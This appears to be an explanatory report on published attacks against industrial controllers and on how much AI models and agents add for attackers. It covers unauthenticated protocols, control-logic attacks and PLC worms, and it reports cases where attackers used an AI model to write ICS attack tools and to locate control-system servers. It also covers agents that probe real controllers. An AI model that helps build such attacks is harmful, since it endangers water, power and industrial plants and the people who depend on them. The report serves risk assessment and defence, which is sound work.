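# Public attack research on industrial control systems and what AI adds to it

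## Industrial controllers, public attack research and the meaning of uplift

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, networks and devices that monitors and runs a physical process, such as treating drinking water, generating electricity or moving parts along an assembly line. Operational technology (OT) is the wider term for all equipment and networks that run physical processes, as distinct from office computers. Since the late 2000s, security researchers have published attacks on these systems in talks, papers, advisories and working code. Together with product manuals and internet scan data, this material forms a public record that anyone can consult without AI. Most of it predates the large language models that now write text and code on request. How much such a model helps an attacker therefore depends on how far the same attacker could have got without it.

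There is a large body of public research on attacking industrial controllers. In *SoK*, a survey of research on controller security, López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024) collected 133 papers from 2007 to 2023, covering 119 attack methods and 70 defences. They included only papers that tested their method on at least one controller, and found none from before 2007 that qualified. The discovery of Stuxnet in 2010 drew many more researchers to the subject. Wylie (2025), in *Understanding ICS Malware*, counts Stuxnet as the first malware aimed at industrial control systems. The yearly number of papers in the survey peaked in 2020.

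### How a controller runs a process

Many published attacks involve the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a control program and drives actuators such as pumps, valves and motors. Before PLCs, factories used panels of relays, which are electrically operated switches, and changing the process meant rewiring them. The first PLC, the Modicon 084 of 1968, let engineers change the program instead. Engineers call this program the control logic and often write it in ladder logic, a graphical language modelled on relay diagrams.

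A water tank with a pump and a level sensor is enough to show how a PLC works. Suppose the operator wants the water to stand between two and four metres. The PLC repeats a short cycle, the scan:

1. It reads its inputs. The sensor gives a level of 1.9 metres.
2. It runs the control logic. The rule is to start the pump below two metres, to stop it above four, and otherwise to leave it as it is.
3. It sets its outputs. The pump starts.

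Water flows in, the level rises, and the next scan begins with a new reading. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this a closed loop because the output affects the next input. A scan takes milliseconds, and its length should stay constant. If a scan runs too long, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode.

The loop affects attacks in two ways. A false level reading can make a correct program overfill the tank. The loop may also undo a command from outside. If someone switches the pump on while the tank is full, the control logic may switch it off again at the next scan.

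The PLC works with several other computers. Engineers write the control logic with the manufacturer's engineering software, usually on a dedicated workstation, and load it onto the PLC from there. Operators use a screen called the human-machine interface to monitor the level and the state of the pump and to change settings such as the four-metre limit. Some plants add a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, which shuts the process down when a measurement passes a dangerous threshold. All this equipment exchanges data and commands using industrial protocols such as Modbus, which is open and widely used, and S7comm, which belongs to Siemens.

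### Insecure by design

In many of these protocols, a command to start the pump includes no proof of who sent it. The PLC carries it out whether it came from the operator's screen or from a stranger's laptop on the same network. Security researchers call such a device insecure by design, because an attacker can misuse it without needing a software flaw. NIST writes in its list of common weaknesses: "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level."

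The reasons are mostly historical. Early control systems ran on specialised hardware and were not connected to other networks, so outsiders could hardly reach them. Plants later connected them through ordinary Ethernet and internet technology, often without replacing the protocols. NIST estimates that office equipment lasts three to five years and control equipment ten to fifteen, sometimes longer. Updates need thorough testing and often a planned shutdown, and an old controller may lack the memory or computing power for encryption. Secure versions of the protocols have existed for over two decades, but many operators still run the old ones, according to February 2026 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

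Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) show how common the condition is in installed equipment in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*. They took apart 45 product families from ten large manufacturers and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every one, 53 in all, although 74% of the products held a security certificate. None of the systems they examined signed its control logic, so no cryptographic check stopped a controller from accepting a program of unknown origin. Only 17% of the devices had separate modes for running and programming, which can block changes outside maintenance hours.

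The researchers chose products common among the customers of Forescout, the security company where two of them worked, so the figures reflect equipment in service and may overstate the weaknesses of the newest models. Manufacturers disputed some findings, and the two sides never agreed on more than ten of them. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) reports that manufacturers have begun to sell devices with security built in, but that owners will probably rely on insecure older ones for the near future because the equipment lasts a long time.

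### Five kinds of knowledge

An unauthenticated protocol removes one obstacle for an attacker, but others remain. An attack on the water tank could draw on five kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge | In the case of the water tank | Typical public source |
|---|---|---|
| Where devices are | The network address of the tank's PLC | Internet scan data |
| How to communicate with them | The protocol in use, and the stored value that stands for the pump command | Protocol specifications, manuals, software libraries |
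| What flaws they have | A weakness in this model and version, such as a password fixed at the factory | Advisories, papers, talks |
| How control logic can be altered | A way to replace the rule that starts and stops the pump | Manuals, engineering software, papers |
| What a change does to the physical process | Whether a higher stop level floods a building, trips a safety cut-off or merely brings out a technician | Engineering textbooks, seldom the drawings of one plant |

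Someone can have one of these without the others. For example, scan data may show a PLC's address but not whether the PLC runs a town's water supply or a test bench.

Communicating with a controller requires general knowledge of its protocol and local knowledge of the site. For an open protocol, the specification gives the structure of every message. Proprietary protocols take more work. Wetzels and colleagues found that recorded traffic omitted rarely used functions and left them guessing at the meaning of some fields, and they then analysed the manufacturers' software. They nevertheless judged that a teenager with some practice in hacking contests, a few weeks to spare and free tools could work out most proprietary extensions of Modbus. This is an expert opinion that they did not test. As for local knowledge, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLCBench* that PLCs label values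 differently. One may store the command for a pump under a name, another in a register that has only a number. A specification explains how to change a register but not which one an engineer assigned to the pump at a particular waterworks.

Knowledge of flaws matters less when a device is insecure by design, though it still helps an attacker when a password or some other check stands in the way. Finding new flaws is laborious because the equipment is varied. VxWorks was the most common operating system in the firmware that Wetzels and colleagues examined, yet it accounted for only 22%. They concluded that this diversity makes reverse engineering more expensive and harder to scale.

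An attacker may not need specialized attack tools to alter control logic. Wylie, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, calls any software that can navigate, read or change industrial systems "ICS-capable", which includes Rockwell's ordinary engineering package for its own PLCs. He reserves "malware" for ICS-capable software designed to cause harm and capable of doing so. By that definition, much published research code is not malware, even if others later use it in attacks.

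Opinions about how difficult it is to attack control systems differ most over knowledge of the physical process. *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, by Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, opens by observing that people have described the exploitation of these systems as "both easy and impossible". Both descriptions can be fair, because they fit different aims. López-Morales and colleagues graded attacks by how much an attacker must know about the plant. Knocking a PLC off the network with a flood of traffic can require only its address, and may halt the process. At the other end of their scale, one attack method requires a formal description of how the plant behaves. An attacker often needs little knowledge to stop a process, but much more to steer it to a chosen physical result without the operators noticing. Steering it usually means combining controller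 settings, screen layouts, network traffic and piping diagrams from that particular plant.

A successful command is weak evidence of a physical effect. Zhou and colleagues note that a PLC may accept a new value that does not affect the process, that the control logic may overwrite the value, or that the change may be too small or brief to matter.

All five kinds are also distinct from access. López-Morales and colleagues distinguish attackers who can reach a PLC over the internet from those who need access to the plant's supervisory network, the wiring between controller and sensors, or the device itself. Even a clearly explained method is of little use to someone who has no way to get the access inside the plant that it requires.

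### Baseline and uplift

The baseline is what a given person could achieve without the AI system under assessment. Uplift is the improvement over that baseline. In its simplest form it is a difference between two success rates, for the same people and the same task:

*uplift = success rate with AI and the public record − success rate with the public record alone*

If 10 of 100 novices complete a task using only the public record and 30 of 100 comparable novices complete it when they also have an AI system, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Researchers can't tell much about what AI added from the 30% alone. They can compare time, cost or required skill in the same way. These comparisons matter for experts who would succeed without AI but might finish in two days with it instead of two weeks. Choosing a baseline and running a fair trial are harder.

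Organizations use "uplift" differently, so claims that sound alike can mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

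*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured uplift in biology by comparing novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. On a test of practical virology, the mean score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, an uplift of 22.6 percentage points. On a long-form virology task, the internet group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Uplift can therefore vary greatly between tasks, even when the people and the kind of help are the same.

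The meaning of a ratio also depends on the baseline. The study's overall result is an odds ratio of 4.16, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Applied to a baseline of 5%, that ratio gives a success rate of about 18%, a gain of 13 points. Applied to a baseline of 50%, it gives about 81%, a gain of 31 points. An uplift of two points can likewise describe opposite situations. A rise from 95% to 97% means that the public record alone was enough for almost everyone, while a rise from 1% to 3% means that almost everyone fails with or without AI. Reports of uplift should therefore include both success rates.

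The five kinds of knowledge complicate the calculation further, because an attack may need several of them in sequence. Suppose that 40% of novices can communicate with the tank's PLC and that 5% of those produce the physical effect they wanted, so that 2% succeed overall. An AI system that raises the first figure to 80% without changing the second doubles the overall success rate to 4%, but 96% of novices still fail. For a similar reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies should measure success at several points along a procedure instead of only at the end.

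### Available and usable

Finding a document proves that the information is on the internet, but evidence that a novice can use it has to come from people who try. A novice has to find the relevant paper among hundreds, see that it concerns a different version of the controller, fill in the step that the paper omits as too obvious, and work out what went wrong when the device returns an error.

That work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and written sources do not convey. An engineer who has spent years at a waterworks may know at once that a jump in the level reading is only turbulence from the pump, while a newcomer with the same manual may take a day to work that out. Tacit knowledge differs from information that is written down but kept private, such as the drawings of one plant, and having one does not provide the other.

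An AI system could conceivably narrow the gap because, unlike a paper, it can answer questions when something fails. For this reason, the laboratory study identifies novices' reactions to errors as worth observing, and it recommends that researchers record how participants use the system as well as whether they succeed. The study concerns bench work in biology, which depends more on manual skill than work at a keyboard does. A PLC returns error codes that a user can paste into a chat window, although the user may not be able to see the pump and water it controls.

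## Four views of what AI adds to the public record

Analysts who agree that many industrial controllers are insecure by design disagree about how much AI helps someone who wants to attack them. Their arguments support four views:

1. AI adds little, because people could already misuse exposed devices with public tools and the manufacturers' own software.
2. AI turns scattered public material into working tools for people who could not have used that material themselves.
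3. AI speeds up the making of tools but leaves physical damage about as difficult as before, because damage depends on process knowledge and testing.
4. AI agents can work out facts about a target that nobody has published. An agent is an AI model that runs software, sees the results and chooses its next step with little human direction.

### AI adds little

AI can't add much where attackers can already do a lot without it. Someone with the manufacturer's engineering software and a connection to an unprotected PLC can already change what the PLC does. According to the Help Net Security article *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, sending such a command "is easy and has been for years". It gives the example of a group that US agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran. Since at least March 2026, the group has reached American PLCs by installing legitimate configuration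 software and opening a connection that the devices accept. The group needed no software flaw, and the article attributes no part of its method to AI.

Even warnings about AI can support this view. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), warns of attackers who use AI to write tools against Siemens controllers. It lists familiar weaknesses: known flaws, default or missing passwords, and PLCs that anyone can reach from the internet. Siemens said the advisory "does not describe new vulnerabilities", according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. The company added that the attackers were using "new techniques", so AI may still have changed how people exploit the old weaknesses.

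AI may not help experts, and may even hinder them. The security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack from one PLC model to another, and conceded that the same researcher could arguably have done it sooner and more cheaply without AI. It also observed that attackers still have easier ways to cause many kinds of disruption than the kind of attack it developed. Attackers who can use those easier methods have less to gain from AI help with exploits.

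People who make the claims behind this view usually don't draw its conclusion. Techzine, a technology news site, quotes the security specialist Heinemeyer, who worries less about states abusing obscure protocols than about utilities with "shoddy internet connections and default credentials". Those weaknesses are old and simple, but he also thinks automatic scanners and AI-driven tools make these utilities more vulnerable by the day.

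If misuse is so easy, the small number of damaging attacks needs an explanation. The security company Waterfall counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says such attacks are rare because organized criminals want money and hurting people is bad for business, while governments fear retaliation. If he is right, better tools would change little for these groups. Help Net Security gives the opposite explanation, that many people want to destroy a plant but few know how. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out people who tried and failed and people who never tried.

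### AI turns public material into working tools

The best-known statement of this view comes from the five agencies, which write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools for industrial systems. In their account, an attacker collects public information about weaknesses, finds exposed PLCs through scanning services, and has an AI system write scripts that use both. If a script fails, the AI system can quickly revise it. All of this information was already public, and AI takes over the work of combining it.

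How much difference that makes depends on what kept people from doing the work earlier. *Your industrial control equipment was too annoying to hack*, a blog post from the security firm Volkis, argues that obscurity and tedium used to protect control systems and no longer do. As evidence, the author describes giving Claude, a language model from Anthropic, a mobile app with lightly disguised code, and says the disguise no longer slowed him down. This is one professional's experience with a phone app, from which he infers that the same is true of industrial equipment.

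Even so, the argument is plausible, because a feasible task can still put most people off. Supporters of the first view can cite Wetzels and colleagues' judgement that a teenager needs only a few weeks for most proprietary Modbus extensions. But few people will spend weeks on a protocol when easier targets exist, and more might try if it took only an afternoon.

Officials and industry analysts expect the number of capable attackers to grow. Nick Andersen, who heads cybersecurity at CISA, called AI "the next evolution" in lowering cost and "barriers to entry", as Kauffman reported in *CISA executive warns OT sector*, which implies that earlier developments had already lowered those barriers somewhat. Harrington told TechTarget that larger attack groups are building their own language models from open source ones, and that these models can draw on past attacks to map out "exactly what they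 need to do". Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner fears that "hacktivists or anyone determined enough" can now learn how control loops in plants work. None of the three cites a test comparing what such people can do with and without AI.

This view claims both that AI saves time and that it replaces expertise. The first claim could be true even if only experts benefit, but the second requires people without expertise to succeed. The industrial security company Dragos found signs of both when it examined an intrusion at a Mexican water utility. Dragos estimates in *AI in the Breach* that AI cut tool development from days or weeks to hours. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT), and Claude identified a server on the office network as a route towards the control systems. Dragos concludes that as AI tools improve, the attacker's "prerequisite skill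 and knowledge of OT decreases".

The case is better evidence that AI saves time than that it replaces expertise. AI helped someone recognize an industrial target, but the attempt to get past the server failed, so the intrusion doesn't show that AI helped anyone control one. Dragos and the five agencies don't compare the attackers with similar people who lacked AI, so their statements about uplift are informed judgements rather than measurements.

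### AI speeds up tool-making but leaves physical damage difficult

A script that can change any value in a PLC is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which value matters. Jimmy Wylie of Dragos argues from this in *ZionSiphon*, his assessment of malware directed at Israeli desalination plants. He considers the program a poor attempt to generate industrial malware with a language model. It looks for software and files that do not exist, probably because the model guessed their names. Wylie argues that better code would not be enough, because the attackers would also have to study desalination, water treatment and the particular plant, which he calls "easily months of effort". They would probably have to break into the plant's network to collect the information.

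The invented names suggest a further difficulty for novices, who most need a model's help but are least able to check it. When a model lacks a fact about a plant, it may produce a plausible guess. An engineer from the plant would notice a wrong guess at once, but a novice has no way to tell and may discover it only when the attack fails.

Testing is the other obstacle. At S4x26, an industrial security conference in Miami, Wylie described his attempt to recreate FrostyGoop, malware that targets Modbus devices, with AI coding assistants. According to IIoT World, an industry news site, attackers must still be able to build a testbed, a stand-in for the target on which they can practise, and design their attack for a specific industrial environment. The site concludes in its own summary, which its editors prepared with the help of AI tools, that AI "does not lower the expertise barrier". That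 claim is stronger than what Dragos has published elsewhere.

In its report on the Mexican utility, Dragos says both that attackers need less knowledge of OT and that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities". These statements are consistent if they concern different parts of an attack. AI may help a newcomer find and approach a control system without offering a new way to damage what that system controls.

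*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes an older version of the argument about machine learning in general rather than language models. It says that advanced attackers could use machine learning to model an industrial process so that fewer of their attacks fail. This would "make the good attackers better" without helping less sophisticated ones. If the same holds for language models, skilled groups would gain the most ability to cause physical damage, whereas the five agencies emphasize that attackers need less expertise.

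Thielemann disputes the premise that plant knowledge is private. She told TechTarget that technical drawings and process manuals "can be ingested at will from public sources". Some of these documents are public, and a manual for a common type of pump is useful at every site that has one. But Wylie's argument depends on information specific to one victim, such as how its engineers connected and configured the equipment. Thielemann does not say how often such details are public.

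Some attackers can also steal private information. Dragos' annual report for 2026, which TechTarget quotes, describes several groups that map control loops and take configuration files and alarm data from inside plants. Dragos says this removes "the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences, but does not credit AI with it in the quoted passages. Such groups can overcome the scarcity of plant knowledge, and a language model might help them read the stolen files faster. That scarcity remains a much greater obstacle for a newcomer who has only a language model and the address of a PLC.

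Stopping a process takes less knowledge than steering it. Wylie's argument is therefore much stronger for attacks that must cause a particular kind of damage, or avoid a safety cut-off, than for attacks that only have to interrupt the process.

Help Net Security accepts that process knowledge has been scarce but thinks that AI has begun to supply it. Its example is the Mexican utility, where Claude recognized the industrial server and explained its importance. The example does not fully support the claim, because the article describes a more specific kind of knowledge as scarce, such as which valve settings will destroy a refrigeration compressor.

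### AI agents can find what nobody published

Someone who can change values in a waterworks' PLC and see the water level might find out by trial and error which register holds that plant's pump command, even if no manual, paper or talk identifies it.

Zhou and colleagues argue that knowledge of a specific target, which attackers once had to gather in advance, is becoming "information that capable agents can recover through interaction". In their PLCBench experiments, AI agents worked with real controllers connected to simulated processes, without a list of what each stored value meant. The researchers describe an attacker's lack of knowledge about a target as "eroding friction", which slows an attack but should not count as a lasting defence.

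If they are right, assessors can't reliably conclude that a model adds nothing just because its answers already appear in public sources. This common check misses whatever an agent discovers after it connects to a device. A trial that compares success rates can capture such discoveries, but only if participants work on a functioning system rather than take a written test.

The argument does not show how large the uplift is, since people can experiment too. A patient technician with the same connection might find the same register. AI's contribution is the difference between the technician and the agent in how often, how fast or how cheaply they find it. Zhou and colleagues had no human participants, so their results show what agents can do under the conditions of the experiment, but not how much they add to what people can do.

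Those conditions favoured the agents in some respects. The agents started with a connection to the PLC, a description of the process and a view of its measurements. No operator intervened, and a wrong guess could not damage physical equipment. In a working plant, a wrong guess may set off an alarm, trip a safety system or break the controller. Forescout's AI-assisted attempt to extend its attack permanently disabled the PLC. As Wylie noted, an attacker without a testbed has to practise on the victim. That is a serious drawback for an attacker who wants a precise, hidden effect, but much less so for one who is content with any disruption.

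Unpublished knowledge could also reach attackers without any experiment. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the security company Kaspersky predict that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates as engineers at industrial firms take their technical problems to public AI models. For this to happen, the models or the companies behind them would have to retain the information, and attackers would have to be able to extract it. The article gives no example of this happening.

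Forescout's argument about the future is relevant to this view, although the company does not claim that agents can discover how a plant works. It accepts that its own experiment needed an expert throughout, and asks what happens as "the amount of expert intervention required continues to fall". A human specialist who adapts an attack to other PLC models has to spend time on each one. If AI does most of that work, each additional model could take less of the specialist's time, and attacks that were too expensive to adapt might become worthwhile.

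Measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some support to the expectation of rapid change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The earlier rate means almost a threefold increase over a year, and the later one roughly a sixfold increase. Two newer models then exceeded both trends, though AISI considers it unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

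AI progress on cyber tasks may carry over only partly to experiments on a physical process. An agent can write code faster than a person can, but a tank still takes the same time to fill. The agent must wait to see whether a change had an effect, which gives operators time to notice the change. Running many agents in parallel would let an attacker test more plants at once, but it wouldn't shorten the wait at any one plant.

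### Where the views agree

All four views can be true of the same waterworks. An experienced engineer doesn't need AI to stop an exposed pump, but someone who has never programmed a controller may. Perhaps neither knows how to damage the pump without triggering its safety cut-off, but an agent that could experiment there unnoticed for weeks might find out.

For this reason, people can hold more than one of these views without contradiction. Dragos expects AI to help newcomers approach industrial systems and thinks that damaging those systems still takes specialized work. Heinemeyer blames default passwords for the danger and thinks AI makes it worse. The five agencies believe that AI changes what attackers can do with known flaws.

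The views conflict when they make claims about the same person and the same aim. One disagreement is whether a given novice could have stopped the pump with public material alone or needed AI. Another is whether an attacker must research a plant for months to cause a chosen kind of damage, or whether an agent can do much of that work. Some views only appear to conflict because they concern different times. Wylie describes what attackers need now, while Forescout is concerned with what they will need if models continue to improve, so both could be right.

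### Four questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to four questions. Each view depends on a different set of answers.

| Question | AI adds little | AI makes public material usable | AI leaves physical damage difficult | Agents find unpublished facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How complete was the public record? | Complete enough to misuse exposed devices | Complete enough, but scattered | Good on devices, poor on individual plants | Incomplete on individual targets |
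| Could non-experts use it? | Yes, for the attacks that matter most | No, or too slowly to bother | Perhaps to cause a nuisance, not chosen damage | Either answer is compatible |
| Does AI close that gap? | There is little gap to close | Yes | For writing tools, but not for causing damage | Yes, with less and less expert help |
| Can AI supply what was never published? | It rarely needs to | It does not need to | No, without access to the plant and testing | Yes, if it can interact with the target |

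The completeness of the public record has to be judged separately for each of the five kinds of knowledge. For knowledge of individual plants, Thielemann and Wylie could each find examples that support their view, and only a systematic survey of what is public about a range of plants would show whose examples are typical.

It is harder to tell whether non-experts could use the public record, because past attacks are a biased sample. They show what some people managed without AI, but usually not how much training those people had or how many others gave up. A successful attack by a known beginner would be strong evidence that non-experts can do a lot with the record alone. The absence of such attacks would be weaker evidence that they can't, since beginners may have had no reason to try.

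Uplift trials could test whether AI closes the gap, but what they can show depends on the task. If the task ends when the PLC accepts a command, a positive result would support the five agencies' view but would not bear on Wylie's argument. If the task ends with a chosen physical effect, the result would bear on both.

Testing whether an agent helps people find unpublished facts requires a working system whose details the participants can't look up, and a comparison group that tries the same task without an agent. Mistakes also matter, because an agent that finds the right register after fifty wrong guesses succeeds in a laboratory, but operators at a staffed waterworks might disconnect it after the third.

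## Published attacks on controllers in conference talks and academic papers

Between 2011 and 2024, researchers publicly showed how to stop controllers, replace their control logic, hide the change from a plant's engineers and spread an attack from one controller to another. They worked on laboratory equipment or simulations, not in operating plants. Speakers at security conferences such as Black Hat and DEF CON usually demonstrated an attack on a particular product. Academic papers more often addressed a general problem, such as how an attacker could tailor malicious control logic to a plant without knowing how its engineers had programmed and wired it.

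### Siemens controllers at Black Hat, 2011

In 2011 Dillon Beresford, a researcher at the testing company NSS Labs, wanted to prove that hacking industrial equipment could be cheap. Ralph Langner, one of the analysts who worked out what Stuxnet did, believed that only a few organizations had the know-how for such an attack. Beresford chose the Siemens S7 family, which includes the model that Stuxnet targeted. NSS Labs spent $20,000 on equipment, and he did most of the work in his bedroom in a couple of weeks, Robert McMillan reported for CIO magazine.

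Beresford found that he could read and change data in the controllers' memory even with password protection on. He also found a login that Siemens had left in one model's firmware, the permanent software inside the device. According to Dark Reading's *Siemens Joins SCADA Hack Demo At Black Hat* (2011), he took about two and a half hours to write code that used this login, although he said he was no expert in industrial control. He switched off a row of controllers from his laptop for a small audience in his hotel room.

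Part of the problem was the protocol's design. *Siemens SIMATIC Controllers Password Protection Vulnerability*, an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, confirms that four S7 models accepted genuine commands that an attacker had recorded and replayed. The protocol worked as specified, but it neither checked the sender nor encrypted the content. An attacker needed access to the PLC or to the plant's automation network.

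Beresford and Brian Meixell had planned to speak in Dallas in May 2011, but the talk was cancelled at the last minute because the information seemed too dangerous, according to eWeek's *Siemens, DHS Ask Researcher to Cancel SCADA Vulnerabilities Talk* (2011). At Black Hat that August, Beresford described the flaws but withheld 15 exploit modules to give Siemens' customers time to install fixes.

He told his audience, "Average guys sitting in their basements can pull this off." He was new to industrial control, but he looked for security flaws for a living and had a set of controllers to practise on. His two weeks of work are therefore good evidence of what a security professional could do without AI, but weak evidence about novices.

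The demonstration also ended at the controller and did not show how to make a particular pump misbehave. Sun, Mera and colleagues (2021) reviewed thirty years of research on attacks that alter control logic and on defences against them in *Attacks on Industrial Control Logic and Formal Verification-Based Defenses*. They judge that an attacker who probed these controllers' memory would have only a small chance of matching values to equipment correctly. ICS-CERT was similarly cautious, writing that the full impact depended on factors unique to each organization.

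### Fitting malicious logic to an unknown plant

Stuxnet carried ready-made control logic for one plant, whose layout its developers probably knew in advance. In *On Dynamic Malware Payloads Aimed at Programmable Logic Controllers*, Stephen McLaughlin of Pennsylvania State University asked whether malware could attack a plant without that preparation. According to McLaughlin, most people in 2011 thought it could not. He proposed malware that would search the control system for clues to how the process works, what equipment the plant uses and which operations are unsafe, then assemble malicious logic for that plant.

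McLaughlin concluded that such malware could at least cause unsafe behaviour in an arbitrary process, and that this "significantly lowers the bar" for attacks. He imagined a few skilled people writing it and unskilled insiders or amateur hackers using it. People now have much the same worry about AI, that many people without expertise can use a tool that has it built in. In 2011 the malware was mostly a design, and McLaughlin listed most of the steps the attack would need as open problems: reverse engineering the control programs, identifying the plant's equipment and constructing the final logic.

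A year later, McLaughlin and McDaniel (2012) automated one of the hardest steps, matching the variables in a PLC's program to the plant's equipment. *SABOT* assumes an attacker who already understands how the plant behaves. At the water tank, this attacker would know that the pump starts when the water is low and stops when it is high, but not which variable stands for the pump. The attacker describes the known behaviour in a formal language, and SABOT then reads the program from the PLC and looks for variables that behave as described. The researchers write that, in most cases, the only other way to match variables to equipment is to go to the plant and read the labels on the wires.

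SABOT was tested on control programs for five small systems: a container-filling line, a motor, a set of traffic lights, a tank for neutralizing acid and a railway junction. Given a complete and correct description of the system, it produced correct malicious logic for all five. When the systems had features missing from the description, it still succeeded in most cases for four of them. Every analysis took less than two minutes.

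However, SABOT could fail when a system had even a small feature that the attacker had not described. When the researchers added an emergency stop button, for example, SABOT could not identify any devices in two of the systems. They suggest a way to write descriptions that allow for such a button, but an attacker would also have to anticipate other unknown features.

SABOT is an important precedent for the view that AI agents can discover unpublished facts about a plant, because a conventional program did so long before anyone tested language models on controllers. The program analysed the control logic, so it did not have to try values on running equipment and risk setting off an alarm. A fair estimate of what an AI agent adds to this task would compare it with such software as well as with a person experimenting by hand.

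SABOT has limits as a precedent. It needed a connection to the PLC, a way to read the PLC's program and an accurate description of the plant. McLaughlin and McDaniel say it is "not for adversaries that do not understand the behavior of the victim plant". For that reason, López-Morales and colleagues place it at the top of their scale of required plant knowledge. SABOT also dealt with on/off variables and timers, whereas someone who wants to damage a reactor through its temperature has to know how far and how fast the temperature must change. The tests measured whether SABOT matched variables to devices correctly, not whether it could cause physical damage.

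Some plants are easier for an outsider to describe than others. McLaughlin and McDaniel point out that railway switches and electrical substations operate partly in plain view, and that manufacturers publish data sheets and sample control logic. Sun and colleagues add that processes in the same sector resemble one another. An outsider would learn much less by watching a chemical plant from the street than by watching the signals at a railway junction.

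Sun and colleagues note that McLaughlin's two papers covered only Siemens devices and gave little detail on how the researchers had reverse engineered the control programs, which a reader would need to repeat the work. Keliris and colleagues later gave a fuller account for another family of controllers and showed that some physical characteristics of a process can be inferred from its control program.

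At DEF CON in 2015, Marina Krotofil and Jason Larsen discussed what an attacker still has to work out after gaining control of a chemical plant's equipment. They used a simulated plant and treated its chemistry and physics as the attacker's main difficulty. Changing a valve setting affects temperatures, pressures and flows elsewhere, and the plant's controls respond to those changes. The talk made public a way of thinking about physical damage but gave no details of any operating plant.

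A later paper, *PCaaD* (Green, Knowles and colleagues, 2021), argues that attackers can partly avoid the need for so much information about each site, because programmers ordinarily build control logic from library functions, which are ready-made blocks of code. An attacker who recognizes a block can exploit it in any system that uses it, to extract operating data or change how the logic behaves. The researchers confirmed this with practical attacks on widely used PLCs.

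Their result weakens the claim that every target requires new research, but only for part of the work. An attacker who recognizes a block in the tank's program might learn that the PLC regulates a level and where it stores the upper limit, but would not learn from the block whether the tank has an overflow pipe.

### Controllers as a route to other machines

At Black Hat in 2015, Klick and colleagues showed that an attacker could use an internet-facing PLC to get into the network behind it. They added code to a Siemens PLC's control logic to find other devices and relay traffic to them. Sun and colleagues describe the result as a gateway to a network of PLCs. The attacker needed access to the first PLC but did not need to understand the industrial process, because the aim was to reach other machines. An exposed PLC that runs nothing important can therefore still be a risk, since it may share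 a network with one that does.

In 2016 Spenneberg, Brüggemann and Schwartke, of the German company OpenSource Security, built a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device, that needed no ordinary computer. They describe it in the abstract of their Black Hat talk, *PLC-Blaster* (2016). The worm ran on Siemens S7-1200 programmable logic controllers (PLCs) alongside the original control logic, searched the local network for more of them and installed itself there. It used less than 5% of the time that the controllers allowed by default for one scan, leaving plenty of time for the original program. Through a remote connection, the researchers could change any input or output of an infected PLC.

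The protocol had been a substantial obstacle because free software supported only the version used by older Siemens models. Siemens had introduced a new one with the S7-1200, which the researchers had to analyse and implement themselves. Their work was soon out of date for new equipment, as Siemens changed the protocol again in version 4 of the S7-1200 and in the larger S7-1500, neither of which was susceptible to the worm.

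Owners of the older versions could also stop the worm with a setting called access protection, but by default those versions let anyone on the network replace the program. Two other features were supposed to protect the program, one by preventing copying and the other by keeping people from reading or altering it. Siemens had built both into its engineering software and not into the PLC, so the researchers' own software could ignore them.

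Outside experts disagreed about how useful such a worm would be. In SecurityWeek's *PLC Worms Can Pose Serious Threat to Industrial Networks*, Jalal Bouhdada of the consultancy Applied Risk expected real attackers to use one eventually, and noted that this was the first PLC worm made without a large budget. Martin Jartelius of the security company Outpost24 considered worms too noisy to be worth most attackers' time. The evidence supports him on noise, since each infection interrupted the PLC for about ten seconds and produced unusual network traffic, both of which could alert operators. Jartelius was more concerned about the remote control function, which an attacker could use without a worm.

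The worm also had to reach its first PLC. Its creators thought it would most likely arrive through a supplier or someone who tampered with a device in transit, and few novices could arrange either.

Six years later, *Evil PLC Attack* (2022), from the industrial security company Claroty, reversed the usual direction of attack by describing how a compromised PLC can be used to attack the workstation of an engineer who connects to it. From there, an attacker may be able to reach other controllers that the same engineer maintains. The attacker must already control one PLC and then wait for an engineer to connect, or provoke one into connecting. Claroty reports findings for products from seven manufacturers (Ovarro, B&R, Schneider Electric, General Electric, Rockwell Automation, Emerson and Xinje), which makes the weakness harder to dismiss as one company's mistake.

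### Hiding the change from engineers

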